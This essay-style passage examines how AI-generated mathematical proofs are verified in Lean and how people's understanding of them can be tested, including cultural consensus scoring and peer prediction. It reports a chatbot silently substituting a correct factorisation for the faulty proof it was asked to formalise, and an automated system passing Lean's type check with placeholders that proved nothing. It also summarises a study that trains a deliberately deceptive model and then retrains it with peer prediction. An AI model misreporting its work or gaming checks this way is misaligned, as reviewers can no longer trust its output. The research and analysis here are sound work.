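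A statement is much shorter than its proof, and a specialist can often read one in an afternoon, but the reading has to include every definition and assumption that the statement relies on. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) gives two examples from one theorem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An automated system then tried to formalise the disproof, but Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the type check but proved nothing. A second team finished the formalisation by listing the two deepest results as unproven assumptions. This was a respectable approach, since mathematicians had established those results long before, but a reader who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof wouldn't know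 about the assumptions.

### A certificate for a different proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not be the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level theorem: if

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The chatbot silently used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

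If a student had written the faulty proof, a teacher who looked only at Lean's verdict would have passed the student. The verdict would have been correct about the theorem and the chatbot's proof, but useless for checking whether the student understood.

The same thing can happen at the frontier of research. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they do not. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports the company's claim that its model found the proof in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

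Bastounis and colleagues found that the written proof differs from the Lean version. In one place, the written paper bounds *m* derivatives of a quantity using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, a weaker result. In another, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

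That would be a good explanation, but an examiner still can't use the checked code to grade answers about the unchecked paper. If she asks how many extra derivatives the estimate needs, a mathematician who has studied the paper will answer four, and one who has studied the Lean code will answer five.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. If they are right, no program could resolve the ambiguities in every possible text. This is little evidence about ordinary papers, where readers can usually ask the author what a sentence means.

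### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that unformalised results might contain errors.

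The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also revised 14 more, the article reports. The blogger Zvi adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from the part of the release without Lean proofs. Accounts differ on who found the error. A later Infobae article credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

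Press reports also conflict on how much outside approval the release had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's view, described in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), that publication only starts a process and that people still need time to understand the work.

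Mathematicians who looked at the papers had mixed reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing was so bad that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant and one formally verified. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, although he is the sort of person others would ask to test their understanding of it.

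Where there is no Lean proof, other AI systems can check the argument, but they disagree. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checker called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with it, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it again. The paper refers readers to the tool's own website for details, so these may be its best results.

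OpenAI was more cautious with a smaller set of results earlier in the year. It explains in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. By contrast, Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, but withheld all 1,147 pages while five physicists decide what to do with them. The physicists want to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can neither check the proof nor learn from it.

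### Testing whether someone has understood a proof

In 2012 the mathematics educator Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and his colleagues proposed a seven-part model for testing whether undergraduates understand a proof. The first three parts concern individual terms and steps, and the other four concern the proof as a whole.

The corrected proof about p(x) is short enough to try them on. It factorises p(x) as (x − 1)²(x + 1), then uses the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1. The questions below are illustrations.

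| What the part tests | Example question | Who or what could mark it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of terms and statements | Does the theorem claim anything about x = −2? | Software with a fixed key |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof assume that x ≥ −1, or establish it? | Software with a fixed key |
| Justification of claims | Why can't (x − 1)² be negative? | Lean, if the answer is formal |
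| Main ideas | Summarise the proof in one sentence. | An examiner who has understood it |
| Structure | What are the proof's main parts, and what is each one for? | Software for which steps depend on which, an examiner for their purpose |
| Transfer to another problem | Use the same method to show that x³ − 3x + 2 ≥ 0 when x ≥ −2. | Lean for correctness, an examiner for the method |
| Examples | What is p(x) at x = 0 and at x = −2, and why does the sign change? | Software for the values, an examiner for the reason |

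The transfer question is the most interesting for the regress because Lean can confirm that the student's new proof works even if no one present has understood the old one. A student can't pass by reciting the original proof, since the expression has changed, but one who has grasped the method will factorise the new expression as (x − 1)²(x + 2) and finish as before.

But a student could also use calculus, by finding where the expression is smallest and checking that it is zero there. Lean would accept that proof too, but it would show only that the student knows some calculus, and the student might not have read the original. To tell the two proofs apart, the examiner has to recognise the method. She also has to understand the method to choose a problem where it helps and most other approaches don't.

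A lecturer who has taught the same proof for ten years can easily write a good test on it. When the proof is new and comes from an AI, the examiners first have to understand it themselves. For the unit distance problem, nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day of the announcement that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. According to Park, they said explicitly that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's version before other mathematicians could absorb it. Those nine could probably write a good test on the proof.

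In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) tries to speed up this work for the October release by searching 38 of the 372 families for lemmas, constructions and methods that could be useful elsewhere. Each of these could be a source of transfer questions. Xie leaves their validity and novelty for later study, so an examiner who took a question from the list might be testing people on a method that doesn't work.

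### Whether people need to understand a checked proof

If Lean has confirmed a theorem, perhaps nobody needs to verify that anyone understands its proof. A bank that uses an encryption method needs to know that the method is secure under stated assumptions, and its engineers can rely on a checked proof of this without reading it. Requiring a human to read the proof too would add a less reliable check to a more reliable one. Human referees, for example, could not fully certify the original proof of the Kepler conjecture.

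Checked proofs also let people work together in a new way. Hartnett, who has written a book about Lean, describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct without anyone having to understand them all. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports a similar view from Tao, who thinks that the more strictly people verify AI's output, the more automation they can profitably use. On this view, requiring someone to understand every proof would sacrifice most of what AI could contribute.

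William Thurston's 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" is the classic statement of the opposing view. "What we are producing is human understanding", he wrote (quoted in Collas, 2026). Mathematicians had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over it arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

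Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a reason why this matters to a bank as well as to mathematicians. He argues that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. They may ask for a theorem, get a flawless proof of it, and find that it was the wrong theorem.

Park makes a related argument about overseeing AI. Researchers once trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic (adding numbers as on a clock face) and then worked out that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle. They could see this only because they already knew the mathematics of Fourier analysis. Park concludes that a country that stops training mathematicians will lose some of its ability to inspect the systems it depends on. Yet he also wants AI systems to put the claims behind important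 decisions into a form that a machine can check, though he grants that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

Thurston is persuasive about why people do mathematics, but his argument gives a bank no reason to test its engineers. Cohn's argument does apply to the bank, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he may want, because choosing a good statement requires understanding the subject, not necessarily the proof. Millions of people understand what Goldbach's conjecture means without having a proof of it.

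One good reason for a person to read the proof anyway is that they may notice a mistake in the statement it proves. Anyone who read the one-line proof of the mistyped Goldbach conjecture would see that it never mentions primes, and would find the typing error. The kernel doesn't flag such mistakes. If the contradiction were hidden among 40 assumptions and the proof ran to 1,000 pages, perhaps only someone who understood why the proof worked would notice that it worked for the wrong reason. Software can search for contradictions, but it may miss one, and it cannot detect when a consistent statement isn't what people meant.

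How much understanding to demand therefore depends on the use. Suppose the hospital buys dosing software with a Lean proof that it never orders more than 250 micrograms of digoxin a day for any patient whose recorded weight and kidney function fall within certain ranges. The pharmacist doesn't need to follow the proof, so his colleague doesn't need to test him on it. She should ask him what happens if a nurse enters the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and whether the theorem guarantees anything for a patient outside those ranges, which it doesn't. She can check both answers against the theorem's statement and the software's manual. She should also ask him whether 250 micrograms is safe for the patient in front of him, and she still needs to know pharmacology to mark that answer.

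## Scoring a test without an answer key

So far the colleague has examined one pharmacist at a time. If she gives several of them the same test, she can compare their answers and, under certain conditions, work out how much each of them knows without an answer key.

The method comes from anthropology and psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities). An anthropologist studying an unfamiliar culture often doesn't know the right answers to her questions or which people know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes how the anthropologist J. S. Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The people whose answers agreed most with other people's were also the most consistent when he asked again, which suggested that they knew more. The paper develops this idea into a mathematical model, now known as cultural consensus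 theory. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) works out the details for yes-or-no questions.

### From agreement to knowledge

Suppose two people know the answers to fractions D₁ and D₂ of the questions. When they don't know an answer, they guess, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. On any question, there are two cases:

1. Both know the answer, which has probability D₁D₂. They both give the right answer, so they agree.
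2. At least one of them is guessing, which has probability 1 − D₁D₂. A coin toss matches any other answer half the time, so they agree with probability ½.

Adding these gives

probability of agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2 = (1 + D₁D₂)/2

If the colleague doubles the agreement rate and subtracts 1, she gets the product D₁D₂. She can't recover the two values from one product, since 0.48 could come from 0.8 and 0.6 or from 0.96 and 0.5. But three people form three pairs, and their three products are enough to find all three values.

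Suppose the first and second pharmacists agree on 82% of a long test, and each of them agrees with the third on 74%. Then

D₁D₂ = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64

D₁D₃ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

D₂D₃ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so D₁ is 0.8. Then D₂ is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 and D₃ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

The colleague can now estimate the answer key by a weighted vote. Batchelder and Romney show that each person's vote should have the weight ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), the logarithm of the odds that their answer is right. This is about 2.2 for each of the first two pharmacists and 1.4 for the third. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, an answer that all three give is right with probability 99.7%. If only the third disagrees, the answer the first two share is right with probability 95%. If the first two disagree with each other, the third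 decides the vote, and the result is right only 80% of the time. Overall, about 95% of the estimated key will be correct. With other values of D, one pharmacist can outvote two, as when one has a D of 0.9 and the other two have 0.5.

The same agreement rates would also fit values of −0.8, −0.8 and −0.6, which would mean that all three pharmacists tend to give the wrong answer. The method excludes this by assuming that nobody does worse than guessing. Batchelder and Romney point out that without this assumption, agreement only narrows the key to two possibilities, one with every answer the reverse of the other.

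### Tests on questions with known answers

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Its estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the real answer key. The answer key it reconstructed was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two of them weak, it was right on 37.

In Batchelder and Romney's simulations, ten people answered 50 questions. For people with a true D of 0.8, the estimates were typically off by about 0.09, hardly worse than the 0.085 expected of an examiner with the answer key.

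The method's estimates also correlated at 0.98 and 0.89 with those from the official keys on two university exams. But each class had presumably learned from one lecturer, who probably also wrote the key. If that lecturer had taught something false, the mistake would have appeared in both the students' answers and the key, and the correlation would have stayed high.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that every question has one right answer for everyone taking the test. It also assumes that, given the right answer, people's errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Finally, it treats all questions as equally difficult, but Romney and colleagues found in simulations that fairly large departures from this did little harm.

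With more than three people, the data can reveal some violations. With 24 people, one value of D per person has to explain the agreement rates of all 276 pairs. When 24 people in Guatemala classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, one set of values fitted well. When 23 of them said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, no set did, and Romney and colleagues concluded that these people shared no coherent set of beliefs about this.

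The method produces an answer key, but someone still has to write the questions. An anthropologist can ask whether measles is contagious without knowing how people will answer, but the colleague has to write good questions about a relation she doesn't know.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct. That is reasonable when an anthropologist asks what Guatemalans believe about measles, because their beliefs are what the anthropologist wants to know. The assumption can fail when pharmacists are asked about digoxin, because they could all be wrong about the drug.

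### When everyone has learned the same mistake

Taken together, the 41 students' answers were wrong on only one question. Most of the students said that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, but he hadn't. Romney and colleagues admit that they can never completely guard against such errors, and warn that the method works badly with people who "know" incorrect answers.

An AI's explanation could cause this on a much larger scale. Suppose three pharmacists learn the new relation from the same explanation and carefully apply its rule to every patient, but the rule is wrong for 30% of patients. A fourth pharmacist has learned the true relation.

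The first three agree with each other on every question, so each gets a D of 1. The fourth agrees with each of them on 70% of the questions, so it gets a D of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

| Pharmacist | Answers that are right | D according to the truth | D estimated from agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the three who learned the false rule | 70% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The one who learned the true relation | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

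The estimates have exactly swapped the two kinds of pharmacist, and the estimated answer key follows the false rule. The check that worked in Guatemala does not detect the error, because these four values of D fit all six agreement rates perfectly. If the three pharmacists had made their errors independently, they would have agreed with each other on only 58% of the questions, but the colleague could not calculate that figure without knowing how often they were right.

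Smaller shared mistakes also inflate the estimates. The earlier group had values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. If an explanation leads all three members to the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, their true values fall to 0.62, 0.62 and 0.44, but the estimates rise to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.65.

These estimates may still be useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether people understood an explanation's words. The three pharmacists who follow the false rule did understand them, and their perfect agreement is some evidence of that. It isn't conclusive, since three people can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

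### Making the errors more independent

The easiest precaution is to have the AI explain the relation to each pharmacist separately, in different words and with different examples, and to stop them from discussing it before the test. A confusing sentence would then mislead one person instead of all of them. But if the AI itself is wrong about the relation, every version will contain the same mistake. The pharmacists also lose the chance to learn from each other, and when one does badly, the colleague can't easily tell whether the pharmacist or the explanation was at fault.

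Using different AIs would help more. Suppose three AIs have each found a rule that is wrong for 30% of patients, with independent errors, and each teaches a different group of pharmacists. The colleague compares only pharmacists from different groups. Two such pharmacists agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of questions. Each pair of groups therefore gives a product of 0.16, and the three products together give the correct D of 0.4 for each group. With only two AIs, she would learn the product but couldn't work out the two D values behind it. So she needs three AIs that have each discovered the relation, and perhaps only one has.

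Their errors may not be independent either. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied cultural consensus theory to ten language models' answers to the World Values Survey and compared them with human answers from ten countries. On questions about science and technology, the models' consensus matched the human one less than half the time, yet the models agreed with each other more strongly than people did. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because five of the ten models were from the same family, Qwen, and survey questions about attitudes have no correct answers. Still, an examiner shouldn't assume that AIs with different names make independent errors. Pothugunta and Lalor also warn that a high D shows closeness to the majority, not better knowledge.

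The colleague could instead plant some questions whose answers specialists already know. A few such questions will usually expose a rule that is often wrong but may miss one that is rarely wrong. Adding pharmacists doesn't help, because they would all make the same mistake.

Planted questions are the most direct way to catch a shared mistake, and they also rule out a completely reversed key. They take specialists' time and make the test longer. Their main weakness is that specialists can write them only about pharmacology they already know, so a mistake that affects only the new relation will go undetected.

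### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Cultural consensus theory assumes that people answer honestly, while peer prediction tries to give them a reason to. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can check whether a rating is right. The system uses each person's report to forecast someone else's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast is.

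The first two pharmacists agree 82% of the time, so when the first says "yes", the system raises its forecast that the second will say "yes" from 50% to 82%. Once the second answers, suppose the system divides the new probability of that answer by the old one and gives the first pharmacist the natural logarithm of the result as his score. He gets ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 if they agree and loses 1.02 if they don't. If the second pharmacist is honest, the first gains an average of 0.22 per question by being honest too, but loses an average of 0.75 by always saying the opposite of what he believes. He therefore does better by being honest when the second is honest. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

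Some of the other equilibria are useless to an examiner. If both pharmacists say "yes" to everything, they always agree and earn 0.49 per question under this payment rule, more than twice what they earn by answering honestly. Neither gains by changing only his own answers, and the colleague learns nothing.

Asking people to predict how others will answer can reduce the majority's influence on scores. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, rather than to the most common answers. If 40% of students said that Burton didn't play Spartacus and the group had predicted only 25%, that answer would score well despite being in the minority. This can protect the pharmacist who knows the truth and expects the others to disagree. It would equally protect a pharmacist who held an unusual false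 belief and knew it was unusual.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without ground truth. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

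This rule removes the reward for always saying "yes". If the expert already predicts that everyone will say "yes", another "yes" doesn't improve its forecast, so the score is zero. If all the models and the expert share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which are based on an expert model's forecasts. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert was about a sixtieth of its size. Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Their explanation is that an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more and gets a lower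 score.

The correlation between a model's average score and its actual accuracy varied greatly by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four models and a fairly large expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least two of the models were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, giving mixed results when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, which again requires an answer key, though a small one.

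For the colleague, peer prediction has the same weakness as consensus scoring. It rewards pharmacists for reporting what they believe, and if three of them have learned the same false rule, their honest answers will predict each other perfectly.

No published study appears to have applied either method to people's understanding of AI explanations. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) uses cultural consensus theory, but to study people's opinions about AI. A useful first study would give some pharmacists a correct explanation of drug interactions that specialists understand, and give others an explanation with a deliberate mistake. The researchers could then measure how much the mistake raised the second group's estimated scores, and how many separate sources or planted questions it took to bring those scores back down.
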